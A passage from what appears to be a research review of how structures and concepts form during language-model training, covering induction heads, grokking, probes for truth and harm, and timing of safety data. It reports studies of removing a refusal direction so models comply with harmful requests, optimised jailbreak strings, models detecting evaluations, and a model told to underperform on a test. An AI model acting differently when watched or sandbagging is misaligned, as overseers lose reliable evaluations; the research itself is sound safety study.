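L7H4 was the first head to help with bracket matching. At step 3,000 it did harm, and L7H5 contributed most, closely followed by L7H2. L7H4 helped again at step 5,000, but by the end only L7H2 still did. A researcher who followed only L7H4 might have concluded that the model lost the ability to match brackets between steps 1,000 and 3,000, even though other heads had taken over.

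The circuit also seems to have become smaller. The researchers deleted the components and restored them one at a time, choosing the most helpful each time, until the model regained 80 per cent of its score. This took 24 components at step 1,000, 22 at step 4,000, 16 at step 16,000, 17 at step 32,000 and 13 at the end. This greedy method may not find the smallest set that reaches 80 per cent, so each count is an upper limit on that set's size.

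The eight heads of the first layer changed in a different way. On the four-bracket task, deleting all of them at step 32,000 lowered the score by 2.80, but the effects of deleting them one by one added up to only 0.08. The heads could evidently compensate for one another, so a developer who tested them one at a time would have thought that none of them mattered. By step 143,000, deleting all of them lowered the score by 1.56 and the individual effects added up to 1.33, so they had lost most of this ability to compensate, although the intact model scored about 3.5 at both checkpoints.

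The geometry of individual heads would not have revealed this. The sum of the heads' steepness values had a correlation of 0.71 with the sum of their individual deletion effects, but only 0.03 with the effect of deleting them together. Measuring pairs of components jointly did only slightly better. Interactions in the geometry had a correlation of about 0.15 with interactions in the deletion effects, compared with 0.05 for pairs outside the circuit.

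### From explaining changes to predicting them

In 2023 a reader asked Hoogland and colleagues whether they expected to see the conditions for a transition before it happened. Daniel Murfet, a co-author, replied that in their limited experience a transition did show up in the geometry before it showed up in the model's performance, but that he didn't know whether this would be early enough to catch a structure as it started to form. Later studies have mostly matched geometric changes to events that researchers could already measure, such as the formation of induction heads. The main exceptions are the code-specialised head and the multigram circuit, and in both cases researchers needed other methods to establish what the heads did.

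Rare concepts are a problem here too. If a concept matters for one token in 100,000, disturbing the weights that represent it might raise the loss on those tokens by 3 nats, but the average loss would rise by only 0.00003 nats. Hoogland and colleagues expect only large-scale changes to produce separate stages in the LLC curve. Measuring the loss only on text about a particular concept, such as deception, would make the signal much stronger. But someone would then have to name the concept and collect the text in advance, which would remove the method's main advantage over a probe.

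A fair test would use a training run that nobody has analysed. Before anyone looked inside the model, researchers would publish a list of the steps and components where the geometry changes most, mixed with an equal number chosen at random. Others would then train dictionaries on the checkpoints either side of each step, without knowing which were chosen at random. If they found more new features where the geometry changes most, developers could use the geometry to decide where to look for features, which takes much more work than measuring the geometry.

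## Changing the training run to see what forms or disappears

A series of checkpoints shows the order in which changes occurred. If structure A appears at step 2,000 and ability B at step 3,000 in every run, B may depend on A. But both may depend on something that formed earlier, or A may be easier to learn. More checkpoints won't show which explanation is right, because all three predict the same order.

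In a forked run, researchers start two or more continuations from one checkpoint, change a single factor in one of them, and compare the results. The continuations share everything up to the fork, so any difference comes from the change or from chance. If researchers block feature A in one continuation and feature B still appears on time, B didn't depend on A.

Chance can strongly affect the outcome of a training run. Barez and colleagues describe 2020 work by Frankle and colleagues, who forked networks and varied only the random noise in training. They then moved the weights in a straight line from one finished network to the other and measured the loss along the way. For forks made early in training, the line could cross a region of high loss, while for later forks it tended not to. An experiment on a forked run therefore needs a control continuation in which only the noise changes, just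 as a count of lost features needs a baseline from two SAEs trained on one checkpoint.

Deleting part of a finished model shows whether the model needs that part now, not whether it needed the part in order to learn. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) point out in *Sudden Drops in the Loss* that deletion can be misleading even about the finished model. A part left over from early training may serve no purpose but be so entangled with other parts that removing it does damage. Most of the experiments below alter a run from its first step instead of from a later checkpoint, but the logic is the same.

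### What makes induction heads form

If "Ada Lovelace" appears in a passage and "Ada" appears again later, an induction head attends to the earlier "Lovelace" and raises the predicted probability of that word coming next. This normally takes two layers. A head in an earlier layer stores at each position which token came before it, and the induction head attends to positions where that stored token matches the current one.

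In 2022, Olsson and colleagues found that these heads formed abruptly, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. In the same window, the models became much better at using earlier context, which the researchers measured by comparing the loss on the 500th token of a passage with the loss on the 50th. To test whether the heads caused the improvement, they made the heads easier to form. An attention head decides where to look by comparing the current token with a vector, called a key, from each earlier token. In the altered "smeared key" design, each head uses

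key = s × (this token's key) + (1 − s) × (previous token's key)

where training sets s between 0 and 1. A head can then search for what came before a token without help from another layer. As Barez and colleagues recount, one-layer models with smeared keys learned to use earlier context, which they otherwise never do, and deeper models learned it sooner.

So a lack of information about previous tokens had been holding the ability back. But the change gives that information to every head, and mechanisms other than induction might also use it. The case for induction heads is strongest in small models, where they are the simplest explanation and deleting them removes most of the ability.

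*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) studied a model simple enough to describe with 19 numbers, three of which together make up an induction head. When the researchers removed the other sixteen, the head formed just as quickly or slightly faster, so in that model it didn't need any other structure to form first. The abruptness may also come partly from combining the effects of many heads. Barez and colleagues cite 2024 work in which many heads gradually became induction-like and only their combined effect looked sudden.

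### Predicting the date

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found a formula for when induction heads start to form. If each training step uses B passages of C tokens, then

steps until formation ≈ e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

The number of weights made no significant difference in models with 50 million to 7 billion weights. Pythia trains on 1,024 passages of 2,048 tokens at each step, which gives about 390 steps, or 0.8 billion tokens. This falls between the checkpoints at steps 256 and 512, which supports the idea that the induction features that appeared much later in Ge and colleagues' crosscoder refined an existing ability.

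Whether a change in the run makes the heads form "earlier" depends on whether training is measured in steps or tokens. By the formula, doubling the number of passages per step cuts the number of steps needed by 23 per cent but raises the number of tokens needed by 55 per cent. Two studies could therefore differ on when the heads form only because they use different units.

The correlation between predicted and observed token counts was 0.986, partly because both counts are a number of steps multiplied by the tokens per step, which ranged from about 500 to 2 million. A formula that gave every model the same number of steps would also correlate strongly with the observed counts. Aoyama and colleagues fitted their formula to dates they had already observed. They repeated six of the settings with two more random seeds and got similar dates, but a real forecast would need a new training setup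 and a prediction published beforehand.

Their experiments on data are better evidence of cause. They trained 60 small models on artificial text built from real word-pair statistics, varying how often a token recurs (frequency) and how often the same token follows it when it does (reliability). Induction heads formed with a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.9, but not with the figures swapped, although both texts contain the same number of repeated pairs (0.1 × 0.9 in each case). On natural text, models given passages of 16 tokens or fewer never formed the heads.

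This is stronger evidence that a structure formed during training than a match between two dictionaries, because the researchers could produce or prevent induction heads by changing the data. They also detected the heads from attention patterns, without relying on a dictionary that might have missed them. The result can still depend on the measure. In some highly repetitive texts where each token was independent of the last, attention patterns showed no induction heads, but other measures detected partial induction-like behaviour.

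### Suppressing syntactic attention

Chen and colleagues studied BERT, which learns by filling in hidden words. Some of its attention heads come to specialise in grammatical links, such as the link between a verb and its object. This syntactic attention appeared over a short period of training, during a steep drop in the loss. Soon afterwards, the models improved on BLiMP, a test made of sentence pairs in which one sentence is ungrammatical.

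To find out whether the first event led to the second, the researchers added a term to the training loss:

new loss = prediction loss + λ × (attention between grammatically linked words)

A positive λ suppresses syntactic attention and a negative one promotes it. The results are averages of three runs after 100,000 steps. The researchers fine-tuned each model on GLUE, a set of language tasks.

| Syntactic attention | Prediction loss | GLUE | BLiMP |
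|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The table supports a weaker claim than Chen and colleagues' conclusion that syntactic attention is necessary for grammatical ability. Guessing would score 0.5 on BLiMP, so the suppressed models still learned a good deal of grammar, and the researchers accept that models eventually find other ways to represent some of it. Promoting syntactic attention did not improve BLiMP scores and made the other scores much worse. The penalty also stops information from passing directly between related words, which might hurt any model, even one that would not have formed specialised heads. Applying a penalty of the same size to unrelated words would show how much of the damage comes from restricting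 attention in general.

When the researchers used a penalty to suppress syntactic attention, the loss began to drop earlier than usual, at around step 6,000, as the model took up some other strategy. If they lifted the penalty well before that point, syntactic attention appeared sooner and more strongly than in ordinary runs. If they lifted it well after, syntactic attention never rose sharply. Lifting it while the model was changing strategy produced the worst models. The small advantage of the 3,000-step version faded with longer training.

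A critical learning period is a period in which a disturbance has lasting effects. Achille and colleagues reported one in 2019 in networks that classify images. According to Barez and colleagues' summary, degrading the data early in training left permanent deficits, while the same degradation later did not. A feature may therefore be missing from a finished model because training removed it or because something else took its place before it could form.

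Aoyama and Wilcox (2025) found that batch size affects when syntactic attention forms, much as it does for induction heads. They also found that specialised heads form around the time when a model's predictions best match human reading times. The match then gets worse while the model continues to improve at prediction.

### Memorised answers in grokking

The best-understood case of disappearance comes from a very small network. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. They trained it repeatedly on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all of those right and nearly all of the others wrong, which means it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the data, accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent,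 a delayed jump called grokking.

The researchers worked out the method the network had learned. It treats each number as a position on a circle, as on a clock face, so that adding two numbers means adding two rotations. It does this at five speeds, or frequencies. The score for a candidate answer c to a + b is roughly a sum of five waves:

score(c) = cos(w₁(a + b − c)) + … + cos(w₅(a + b − c))

At the right answer, every wave peaks and the sum is 5. With equal weight on each of the frequencies this network used, the sum for an answer that is off by one is about −2.

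Because Nanda and colleagues knew the method, they could measure the two solutions separately. They removed everything except the five frequencies to see how well the general method worked alone, and removed only the five frequencies to see how well the network did without it. Training had three phases. The network first memorised, then built the general method while still relying on memory, and finally lost the memorised part. Accuracy jumped during this last phase, called clean-up, after the general method was in place. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) found the same phases, partly overlapping, when networks learned other mathematical operations.

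The memorised answers were first outcompeted and then apparently lost. The measurement alone doesn't prove they were lost, because it can't detect answers that the network still stored but no longer used to produce its output. Weight decay makes removal likely, because it shrinks every weight a little at each training step, and weights that no longer help to reduce the training loss keep shrinking. Without any such regularisation, this network did not grok.

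A network can also regain a solution it has lost. Barez and colleagues cite 2023 work by Varma and colleagues, who explained grokking as competition between a memorising solution and a more efficient general one. The theory predicted that a network that had grokked would go back to memorising if training continued on a much smaller dataset. The experiment, a kind of fork, confirmed this prediction.

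Large language models are trained on most of their text about once, whereas Nanda and colleagues trained their network 40,000 times on fewer than 4,000 examples, with strong weight decay. Barez and colleagues say that no study has shown that the numbers from grokking apply to large-scale pretraining. The useful lesson for method is that a sudden change in behaviour can come long after the structure behind it has formed, and may come from the removal of something else.

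### Abilities that fade and heads that change function

In 2023, Singh and colleagues trained transformers on artificial sequences in which the network could either look up the right label among earlier examples in the sequence, which is in-context learning, or recall it from its weights. In-context learning appeared first, then gave way to recall while the training loss was still falling. Regularisation affected how long in-context learning lasted.

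Here the in-context solution was outcompeted but may not have been lost. Both solutions give the right answer on the training data, so the one that contributes less can disappear without raising the loss. A test of in-context learning shows only which solution controls the output. One could fork the run after the ability has faded and train one copy on sequences whose labels change every time, so that memorized labels don't help. If in-context learning returned much faster than it first formed, some of the machinery behind it had probably survived.

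This complicates safety testing, because an evaluation halfway through training would have found an ability that the final network no longer showed, and nothing in the training loss indicated that the ability would disappear.

*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which carry a compact summary of the task that a prompt illustrates, such as giving the opposite of a word. In language models, function-vector heads matter more for learning a task from a few examples, and some of them were induction heads earlier in training. If researchers tracked only the induction scores of these heads, they would see a structure fade, even though the heads remained and were performing a more complex function.

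In their 2026 position paper, Biderman and colleagues connect the two findings by arguing that language models rely less on induction heads for a task as they store that task in their weights. This complicates the 2022 account of induction heads but doesn't overturn it, because the heads may well have produced the early jump in in-context learning even if they are not the main mechanism in the finished model.

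### Teaching two tasks in a different order

The order of the training data can affect whether two abilities end up in the same parts of a network. In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026) taught two-layer transformers to copy either the first or the last token of a short string, with four worked examples showing which one to copy. In balanced training, the sequences were split evenly between the two tasks throughout. In imbalanced training, 90 per cent of the sequences were copy-last at the start, and that share fell steadily to half.

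All 100 imbalanced networks learned both tasks well enough to handle new sequences, but only 22 of the 100 balanced ones did. To see where the tasks were, the researchers replaced the output of the second layer's attention with its average value:

| Training | Copy-first accuracy | Copy-last accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Imbalanced | 2% | 99% |
| Balanced (the 22 that succeeded) | 52% | 43% |

The imbalanced networks needed this component for copy-first but not for copy-last. The balanced networks did worse on both tasks without it. Their two figures add up to 95 per cent, as one would expect if they still copied one end of the string but which end they copied no longer depended on the task.

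Bruijns and colleagues then fine-tuned the networks to refuse one task and keep doing the other. Early in fine-tuning, balanced networks also refused the permitted task, while imbalanced ones mostly did not. In both kinds, refusal used the same components that had performed the task. Suppressing one behaviour may therefore disturb another because of how the two were taught much earlier. The comparison is slightly uneven because it includes all the imbalanced networks but only an unusual minority of the balanced ones. However, the researchers report similar results across a range of other settings.

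In a second experiment, the networks learned sentences about invented people, with rules such as "Bob is always a builder". The share of training sentences that broke the rules was fixed at 40 per cent for a balanced group of networks and rose from 5 to 80 per cent for an imbalanced group, so both saw about the same total number of violations. Fine-tuning on correct sentences then made both groups follow the rules almost perfectly when writing freely. But when asked directly about a fact covered by a rule, the balanced group gave more probability to wrong answers. The researchers attribute this to more localised representations of the rules in the imbalanced group. Another possible explanation is that fine-tuning more easily undoes what a network learned last, which for the imbalanced group was the rule-breaking.

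Chen and colleagues had taken nearly the opposite view of such schedules, arguing that making early data more uniform encourages simple strategies that help at first but do harm later. The two studies used different data and judged success differently, so both could be right about their own networks. Bruijns and colleagues say it is unclear how far their result extends to larger models, which learn many tasks at once.

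### When to add safety data

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested timing in a much more realistic setting. The researchers trained language models with 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens each. The safety data consisted of harmful web text rewritten to explain the danger, and conversations in which an assistant refuses harmful requests. In one version, they also scattered a special marker through harmful passages to teach the model to predict it when the content was harmful.

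The safety data entered the mixture from the start, after 20 per cent of the tokens, after 60 per cent, or never. Until it entered, the models trained only on text judged safe, so the "never" schedule (100 per cent) amounts to filtering harmful material out of pretraining altogether.

Sam and colleagues tested the models straight after pretraining, after instruction tuning, and after further fine-tuning on harmless maths problems, which is known to weaken safety training. They also attacked the models with strings of text optimised to make them comply with harmful requests. They generated responses with top-k sampling, which picks each token from the ten most likely, and with SafeBeam, which develops ten candidate responses at once and repeatedly discards the half in which the harm marker is most likely to come next. The table gives the safest starting points.

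| Test | Top-k sampling | SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Straight after pretraining | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After fine-tuning on maths | about 20% | 0% |
| Optimised attacks | Little difference | 20% or 60% |

The results probably split because the two methods rely on different things the model has learned. SafeBeam needs the model to predict the marker accurately, and a model that has seen the marker since the first step has had the most training on it. Top-k sampling makes no special use of the marker, so safety depends on what the model tends to write. Sam and colleagues hypothesise that, in this case, safety training may have a deeper effect once the model has a stable grasp of language. This hypothesis doesn't explain why a later start did better against optimised attacks under SafeBeam.

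Linear probes separated safe passages from harmful ones best in the models trained on safety data from the start, especially with markers. Yet those models were not the safest under ordinary sampling, so a clearer internal distinction between safe and harmful text did not by itself produce safer behaviour.

Starting early did not obviously reduce ability. Average scores on seven standard tests were 37.2, 36.7, 35.6 and 36.1 per cent for starts at 0, 20, 60 and 100 per cent. With top-k sampling, the models that started early were also slightly more likely to answer harmless requests.

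The main weakness is that timing and quantity changed together. The safety data was part of the mixture for 600 billion tokens in the first schedule, 480 billion in the second and 240 billion in the third. Sam and colleagues reply that more safety data did not consistently make the models safer, so quantity can't be the whole explanation. But an intermediate amount could work best. Adding the data only during the first 40 per cent of one run and only during the last 40 per cent of another would vary the timing while keeping the quantity equal. The spread they report for top-k sampling comes from generating the responses five times, so it doesn't show how much results would vary between pretraining runs on the same schedule.

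This experiment is the closest in scale to commercial practice, but nobody has identified the structures that its schedules created or prevented. In the grokking and copying experiments, researchers could identify the mechanism that formed and what happened to it because the networks were small and the tasks artificial. For a concept such as harm, there is evidence that the timing of the data changes how a model represents it and how the model behaves, but nobody has yet shown that one schedule produces a particular feature and another prevents it.

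## Probing successive checkpoints for honesty, harm and refusal

A dictionary lists whatever features it happens to find, and a concept as rare as deception may not be among them. With a probe, the researcher chooses the concept first and collects examples that do and don't involve it. Most probes are linear. For activations h, the probe calculates

score = w · h + b

and answers "yes" if the score is above zero. Training chooses the direction w and the offset b. A simpler version sets w to the average activation on the "yes" examples minus the average on the "no" examples. The researcher then measures the probe's accuracy or AUC on new examples.

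### Retraining the probe or reusing it

Training a new probe at every checkpoint shows whether the concept is readable there. Training one probe and applying it to every checkpoint shows whether the model stores the concept in the same direction. These invented accuracies are for a probe that separates harmful requests from harmless ones:

| Step | Probe trained at that step | Probe from step 143,000, reused |
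|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 51% |
| 10,000 | 94% | 58% |
| 100,000 | 95% | 91% |
| 143,000 | 95% | 95% |

The retrained probes suggest that the concept formed by step 10,000, while the reused probe suggests that it formed between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Both results could hold if the concept formed early and its direction then drifted.

A reused probe can also fail when the direction hasn't moved. If training adds the same vector to every activation, all the examples may end up on one side of the old threshold, and accuracy then falls to 50 per cent even though w still separates the classes perfectly. The AUC avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the threshold.

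A probe that still works on a later checkpoint doesn't prove that the direction stayed the same. Suppose the two groups' averages are ten standard deviations apart along one direction, with equal spread in every direction. Along a probe direction 60 degrees away, the gap is still five standard deviations, and a threshold halfway between the groups gives fewer than one error in 100. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) therefore compares directions for different tasks both by their cosine similarity and by how well a probe for one task works on another.

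### From grammar to trustworthiness

In *Probing Across Time*, an early probing study of what a model learns first, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021) retrained RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, and tested about 62 checkpoints over a million steps. Linear probes for parts of speech and other grammatical properties made 97 per cent of their total improvement in the first fifth of training. On most tests of facts and common sense, the model took more than half of training to reach 97 per cent of its best score. Many reasoning abilities never developed, and the model did no better than chance at comparing the sizes of objects.

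Liu and colleagues trained classifiers only for grammar. They tested facts and reasoning through the model's own predictions, which show whether the model uses information it has learned. They also tested grammar through predictions, and most of those scores rose as fast as the classifiers' scores, so the change of method doesn't fully explain the gap between grammar and facts.

In *Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained probes on all 32 layers of 360 pretraining checkpoints of Amber, an open model with 7 billion weights. The probes covered five safety concepts: reliability (true or false answers), toxicity, privacy, fairness (stereotypes) and robustness. Their accuracy rose early in pretraining and then fluctuated, and probes on the middle layers were the most accurate.

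Some of these names are broader than what the probes tested. For robustness, the researchers changed the case of 5 per cent of the letters in some film reviews, and the probe had to distinguish those reviews from unaltered ones. A good score means that the model represents unusual capitalisation.

Their steering experiment is more informative. Qian and colleagues took the average difference in activations between positive and negative examples at the halfway checkpoint and added it to the activations of AmberChat, the fine-tuned chat model. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, a combined score for truthful and informative answers rose from 0.37 to 0.68. A vector taken from AmberChat itself gave 0.66. A direction from the middle of pretraining therefore still affected behaviour after the rest of pretraining and fine-tuning. Because the researchers searched for the best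 layer and strength, a comparison with a random vector tuned in the same way would show how much of the gain depended on the direction.

### Truth has no single date

In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) tested how well a probe could tell true statements from false ones at successive checkpoints of OLMo 3. They used minimal pairs, which are statements that differ only in the words that decide the label. In one pair, the first statement says that Bruce Darnell served in the United States Army, and the second says that he served in the Marine Corps. Both statements have the same topic, so the probe can't use the topic to predict the label. Wu and Wei retrained the probe at each checkpoint on a million labelled examples and measured its error as 1 minus the AUC, so random guessing gives an error of 0.5.

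| Model | Early checkpoint | End of first pretraining stage | Released base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 0.286 (step 10,000) | 0.151 | 0.111 | 0.096 |
| 32B | 0.177 (step 15,000) | 0.103 | 0.072 | 0.062 |

The improvement has no obvious starting point, so the date at which truth becomes readable depends on the chosen error cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.2, truth is readable by step 15,000 in the larger model but not yet at step 10,000 in the smaller one. A study with few labels would date the same concept much later. With 1,000 labels, the probe's error on the released 7B model is 0.21, higher than the million-label probe's error at the end of the first stage.

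Part of the improvement must also come from the model learning more facts. A model that has never learned where Darnell served can't distinguish the true statement from the false one, even if it represents truth well for other facts.

In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on examples that each stated two facts in a row, either both correct or both filled in at random. The networks memorised the facts within a few steps, but their activations took longer to separate true statements from false ones along a line.

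The networks had a reason to learn this. If the first statement is false, the second probably is too, so a network that notices can be less confident about it. In the idealised case, the saving on that prediction is

−ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ) bits

where ρ is the share of true examples. This is 1 bit when half are true but only 0.08 bits when 99 per cent are, which may help to explain why the separation forms slowly. Real text has some of the same structure. In a collection of news articles, Ravfogel and colleagues found that two events from one article were both false about twice as often as chance would predict.

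To test this order in a large model, researchers could probe each checkpoint only on facts it already completes correctly. If the error still fell, the model would be improving its representation of truth as well as learning facts.

A representation of truth seems to be absent at the start of training. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) gave Llama 3.1 8B random weights and trained four kinds of probe on statements about animals. The probes' AUCs were between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for all four on the trained model.

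### Reading the concept or reading the words

A probe for harm may only be detecting vocabulary. Harmful requests mention explosives more often than harmless ones do, and even a network with random weights encodes in its activations which words it was given.

A control task tests whether the probe is powerful enough to memorise words. The researcher gives every word an arbitrary label, trains the same kind of probe to predict it, and subtracts that accuracy from the accuracy on the real concept to get the probe's selectivity. A probe that scores 97 per cent on the concept and 92 per cent on the arbitrary labels has a selectivity of only 5 points, so memorised words could explain most of its success. They couldn't explain most of it if the probe scored 55 per cent on the arbitrary labels. Liu and colleagues used a similar baseline, a classifier that sees only a random vector for each word.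 Wu and Wei ran no control tasks and relied on their minimal pairs.

A probe with high selectivity may still be detecting a topic that correlates with the concept. Researchers can check for this by testing the probe on a different kind of text. Reblitz-Richardson (2026) did this in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, using 37 early checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B, one every 1,000 steps, or roughly every 2 billion tokens. The table gives the first checkpoint at which each probe's accuracy, averaged over layers, reached 70 per cent, and the accuracy of a classifier based only on which words a sentence contains.

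| Concept | Example of a contrast | Word-only classifier | First step at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morally loaded words | "betrayed" or "greeted" | 86% | 1,000 |
| Sentiment | "excellent" or "terrible" food | 80% | 2,000 |
| Morality in context | lying "to protect" or "to humiliate" | 63% | 5,000 |
| Grammar | normal or scrambled word order | 59% | 6,000 |

The more easily a concept can be identified from words alone, the earlier it appears in training. As Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges, this timing therefore can't show when the model began to represent morality rather than vocabulary.

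The stronger test used four kinds of context, such as the motive for an act or the person it affects. Reblitz-Richardson trained the probe on three of them and tested it on the fourth, which shared almost none of the deciding words. Accuracy was 55 per cent at step 0, 67 per cent at step 2,000 and about 82 per cent from step 9,000 onwards. A word-only classifier scored about 60 per cent. By around 19 billion tokens, this small model represented information about the examples beyond what single words carry. That information may have been simpler than morality, since many of the immoral versions also describe a more unpleasant outcome. Testing the sentiment probe on the same sentences would help to determine whether it was.

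Once a probe is nearly perfect, its accuracy can't show further improvement. The probe for morally loaded words reached 94 per cent by step 4,000 and then stayed level, so Reblitz-Richardson added random noise to the activations and recorded how much it took to bring accuracy below 60 per cent. Relative to the size of the activations, this amount hardly changed, going from 13.8 at step 4,000 to 15.0 at step 36,000. The absolute amount fell from 18.3 to 4.7, but this doesn't show that the representation became more fragile, because the activations shrank and the same noise does more damage to smaller activations.

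### Harm before refusal

A model can distinguish harmful requests without refusing them. In chat models, a single direction in the activations often has a large effect on refusal. Researchers find this direction by subtracting the average activation on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones. Removing it from the activations makes the model comply with harmful requests, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones.

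*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) tested whether safety training creates the refusal direction by comparing chat models' refusal directions with the activations of their base models. The base models' activations also had a high cosine similarity with the direction on harmful prompts and a low one on harmless prompts. The paper concludes that safety training repurposes an existing direction.

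Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, extracted a refusal direction from the base model. For Llama 3.1 8B, it had very little similarity to the directions from the later models. The chat model refused 98 per cent of harmful requests. Removing its own refusal direction cut this to 1 per cent, but removing the base model's direction cut it only to 95 per cent. By contrast, when probes for truth trained on the base model were applied to the fine-tuned models, their accuracy on six sets of statements was within 4 percentage points of that of the fine-tuned models' own probes.

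The two results on refusal can both hold. Suppose that in the base model, harmful and harmless requests differ by 3 units along a direction for vocabulary and by 1 unit along the direction the chat model later uses to refuse. The later direction already separates the requests, but the average difference between them points mostly towards vocabulary, so its cosine with the later direction is only 1/√10, or about 0.32. The results may also differ because Du and colleagues chose the candidate direction with the most effect on refusal, and the base model refused too rarely (21 per cent of harmful requests) to make that choice reliable.

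The base model may represent harm here, or something that usually accompanies it. Wu and Wei built pairs of requests that better separate the two. In one pair, the harmful request asks for a printer that can produce passable "twenty pound notes", and the harmless one asks about "stage money". They tested such pairs on finished base models, but across pretraining checkpoints they tested only truth. Running the harm pairs through the same checkpoints would show when the distinction forms.

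*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) compared OLMo checkpoints from successive training stages, using 60 harmful prompts. The base model seldom refused, and removing its estimated refusal direction made almost no difference. After supervised fine-tuning, the model refused nearly every prompt, and removing the direction made it refuse less often. Removal had a larger effect in later checkpoints, although the direction itself hardly changed. The stages differ in data as well as method, so the comparison doesn't show what caused the increase.

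This timing depends on the training recipe. Including safety text in pretraining can make the behaviour appear earlier. In *Beyond Safe Data* (2026), such text cut the success rate of one set of attacks on the base model from 9.9 per cent to 2.9 per cent or less. Refusal directions found partway through safety training can also last. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) collected several during its own training method. Each of three finished models had four to six of these directions that, when added one at a time, still made it refuse over a fifth of harmless requests.

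### Awareness of being tested

If a model can tell a test from ordinary use, its behaviour in the test may not predict its behaviour elsewhere. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, followed this ability through four stages of OLMo 3. They built a probe from 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they described a real user or an evaluator. They then tested the probe on benchmark questions and real conversations.

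The base models already separated benchmark questions from real conversations, and separation improved after supervised fine-tuning. A control with random directions indicated that the result was specific to the probe. The probe's direction barely changed after supervised fine-tuning, with cosine similarities of at least 0.998 between the later stages. The base model's direction was less similar to those later directions, with cosines of about 0.72 in the 7B model and 0.83 in the 32B model. However, benchmark questions also differ from real conversations in topic, style and length, so a probe may score well on this test by detecting style.

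The models rarely mentioned being tested. Another language model flagged some sign of it in 0.5 per cent of the 7B base model's responses and 3.7 per cent after supervised fine-tuning. In the 32B model, the share rose from 0.9 to 3.4 per cent after supervised fine-tuning, and to 6.1 per cent by the end of training. The first rise could partly come from format, because the base models answered directly while the reasoning models wrote out their reasoning first. The probe's score on a prompt also poorly predicted whether the model would mention a test. The correlation never exceeded 0.19, and in most of the six models studied it was no better than for random directions.

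Reinforcement learning seems to make models mention being tested more often. *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3* (Bharadwaj and Kirk, 2026) reports that the rate roughly doubled between two versions of the 32B model, which differed only in that one had about three more weeks of this training. A commercial model may show the same trend. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by FAR.AI, quotes Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.5 as saying that such remarks increased during training.

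### Three dates for one concept

Researchers can date a concept's emergence in at least three ways: by when a probe can first read it, when changing it first alters the model's output, or when the related behaviour first appears. The table combines results from different models, so its rows are not timelines of a single training run.

| Concept | Readable | Changing it alters output | Behaviour appears |
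|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | Increasingly, throughout pretraining (OLMo 3) | By the end of pretraining (Llama 3.1 8B) | Not dated |
| Morality in context | Between steps 2,000 and 9,000 (OLMo 2 1B) | No controlled test | Not dated |
| Harmful requests | By the end of pretraining (several base models) | Clearly after supervised fine-tuning (OLMo) | Refusal is rare in base models and usual after supervised fine-tuning |
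| Being tested | By the end of pretraining (OLMo 3) | By the end of pretraining (OLMo 3) | Remarks are rare, but more common after supervised fine-tuning |

The second date depends on whether researchers add a direction or remove it. In Du and colleagues' Llama base model, adding the refusal direction raised refusals of harmless requests from 1 to 59 per cent. Removing it lowered refusals of harmful requests only from 21 to 17 per cent, so the model hardly relied on the direction even though adding it could cause refusals. Heidari and colleagues added their test-awareness direction but did not remove it, so their result doesn't show that the models rely on it.

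A direction can also predict a property well but have almost no effect on behaviour when added to the model's activations. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, trained a probe for test awareness on Llama 3.3 70B. Its AUC was 0.816, against 0.517 for random directions and 0.584 for a classifier that used only prompt length. They then told the model to do badly on a test of hazardous knowledge, which cut its accuracy from 58.6 to 15.6 per cent. Steering with the probe's direction recovered less than 5 per cent of the loss, while a sentence telling the model that it was in deployment recovered 83 per cent. The model's behaviour could therefore respond to this information, but either the information acted through something other than the probe's direction or steering at one layer was too crude.

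Probe results and model output can also diverge late in training. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) followed a version of OLMo 3 7B through 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning on code. The model's recall of obligations stated in the prompt fell from 59 to 51 per cent, while probes retrained at each checkpoint showed no trend. Judged by its output alone, the model would have seemed to be losing the information, but much of it was evidently still readable. The absence of a trend doesn't prove that all of it remained.

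### Deception and personas

None of these probing studies shows when deception or personas, the characters a model can adopt, form during training. *Where does hint following and concealment arise*, a LessWrong post, compares how OLMo 3 follows hints and conceals them at four stages, from pretraining to reinforcement learning. It studies what the model writes, so it can show when the behaviour appears but not when the representation behind it forms.

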